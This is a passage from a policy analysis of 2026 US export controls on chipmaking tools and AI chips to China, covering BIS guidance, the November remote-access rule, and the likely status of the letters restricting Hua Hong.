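Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Bloomberg TV, "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting." Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026) published the remark at 8:13 a.m. Beijing time on 15 May, so he could speak only for the first day. Trump's comments later, on the flight home, suggested that the two sides had said little about AI and chips beyond cooperating on AI safety standards, according to CSIS. CSIS also found no explicit mention of these technology disputes in either government's official summary.

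Lower-ranking officials may still have discussed the letters, perhaps in Vice Premier He Lifeng's call with Greer and Bessent on 30 April. If the letters came up then, the leaders had less need to raise them.

Beijing doesn't seem to have been eager to bargain for relief at the May summit. That fits poorly with the simplest bargaining explanation, in which Washington imposed the restriction in April so that it could trade it away in May. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes the silence on chip controls partly to China's progress towards self-sufficiency, which had made relief less urgent. Beijing's reported quota for domestic equipment also gave it limited reason to make concessions for access to American machines at two factories.

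Officials would have had reason to act in April whether they wanted a lasting control or something to trade. Huali was aiming for its first 7-nanometre capacity by the end of the year, and waiting until after the summit would have given Hua Hong several more weeks of deliveries.

### The "loopholes" that BIS closed

The measure that China's commerce ministry criticised on 4 June had nothing to do with chipmaking tools. It was BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on Sunday 31 May, and it concerned AI chips for Chinese companies' operations abroad. The confusion it addressed had built up over several years:

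1. In November 2023 BIS began to require a licence to send advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever in the world the chips were going.
2. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to another section of the EAR, as part of a new worldwide licence requirement.
3. In May 2025 the Trump administration said that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements. Some exporters then wondered whether the 2023 requirement had lapsed too.
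4. On 31 May 2026 BIS told them that it had not.

A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese AI company, for example, still needs a licence for Nvidia's best chips. Quartz (2026) reports that some such subsidiaries may have bought chips without one during the year of confusion. In *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, Holland & Knight lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) likewise treat the guidance as restating the older requirement.

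Two weeks after the summit, BIS enforced an old control rather than adding a new one. It was willing to annoy Beijing by doing so, but only after letting the doubt last for a year. We can't infer much from either fact about how long BIS will maintain a restriction on Hua Hong.

### Why there may be no general rule

BIS turned its 2022 letters into a general rule within months. If it has not done the same with the Hua Hong letters, that may be because the administration wants to keep them easy to withdraw, or simply because BIS was publishing very little.

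In July, Politico reported former officials' complaints that BIS was slow to decide and had largely stalled, and that its failures might have let thousands of advanced American chips reach Beijing. According to TechNews's summary, the White House replied that anonymous attacks by former officials only proved that the official in charge was decisive and valuable. Later that month Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, sent BIS a letter with a list of questions. By her count, BIS had issued only four Federal Register updates in 2026, the fewest in 24 years. She also wrote that the average time to process a licence application had risen from 38 days in 2023 to 62 days in 2025 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

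Warren is a political opponent of the administration, and former officials may have grievances. But Miller & Chevalier, a law firm that advises exporters and has no obvious reason to exaggerate, also describes BIS as "relatively inactive" over the same period. BIS had published almost no new rules on any subject, so it could easily have failed to write one about Hua Hong without intending a signal.

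Kessler, however, told Congress on 14 July that BIS's penalties had grown from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and pointed to the Applied Materials settlement (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). These cases are good evidence that BIS will punish companies that break its rules, but they reveal little about future policy, because they concern past conduct (Applied's shipments ended in 2022) and the fines fall on the sellers, costing Beijing little. Kessler's prepared statement does not mention Hua Hong or the letters.

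The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is better evidence for lasting policy. It called for closing gaps in the controls on the subsystems of chipmaking machines, so tool controls were part of the administration's declared strategy nine months before the letters. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS planned to carry out the plan's export control measures by the end of September 2026. The large rule that appeared in November dealt with other subjects.

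### The November rule

BIS released that rule in mid-November, and it took effect on the 19th. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists four main changes:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to data centres anywhere in the world if they know that the centres will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China.
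- Exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, with an exception for certain American buyers.
- Foundries and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that an advanced processor made for an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip.
- BIS formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

None of these changes restricts chipmaking tools or names Hua Hong. The rule therefore did not turn the April letters into general policy.

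The third change might still affect Hua Hong indirectly by making it harder for some Chinese chip designers to use foreign foundries. Designers such as Biren would then have more reason to use SMIC or, once its process is ready, Huali. In that case, a control on chips would increase demand for the 7-nanometre capacity that the letters are meant to limit.

The remote access rule also complicates the view that the halt is a bargaining position. Washington issued it about a week after renewing the suspension of the affiliates rule, and Beijing said the new rule went against the two sides' "common understandings", Xinhua reported. The truce evidently did not stop the administration from adding major controls. On the other hand, BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury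 and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Bessent also negotiates with Beijing on trade. If his department helps write export controls, the same people can weigh a restriction on Hua Hong against tariffs or rare earths.

### The letters in December 2026

No public record shows the letters' current status. The table lists four things that could have happened to them and how likely the public would be to find out about each.

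| Possible change | Public evidence by early December 2026 | Would outsiders know? |
|---|---|---|
| BIS widened them to more fabs or suppliers | None | Perhaps not, since new letters would also be private |
| BIS withdrew them | None | Probably, through the companies or the press |
| BIS granted licences for some shipments | None | Probably not, since BIS doesn't publish individual decisions |
| BIS turned them into a general rule | None | Yes, because it would have to publish the rule |

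The best evidence that the restriction continues is the lack of news about a withdrawal. When BIS lifted its restrictions on chip design software in 2025, the change became public quickly. The toolmakers would have less reason to announce a withdrawal this time, because Hua Hong is a small part of their sales, but Beijing and Hua Hong's investors would have welcomed the news. Unless the letters had an expiry date or BIS has quietly withdrawn them, the restriction is still in force.

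Licences are a bigger uncertainty. A toolmaker that applied in early May would have had an answer by early July if BIS took its average 62 days, though Warren's letter cites reports that BIS has held some applications indefinitely. Despite its presumption of denial, BIS could approve spare parts or machines for Fab 6's 28-nanometre line while still blocking equipment for the 7-nanometre project. Some of the halted trade would then resume while the letters ordering the halt remained in force.
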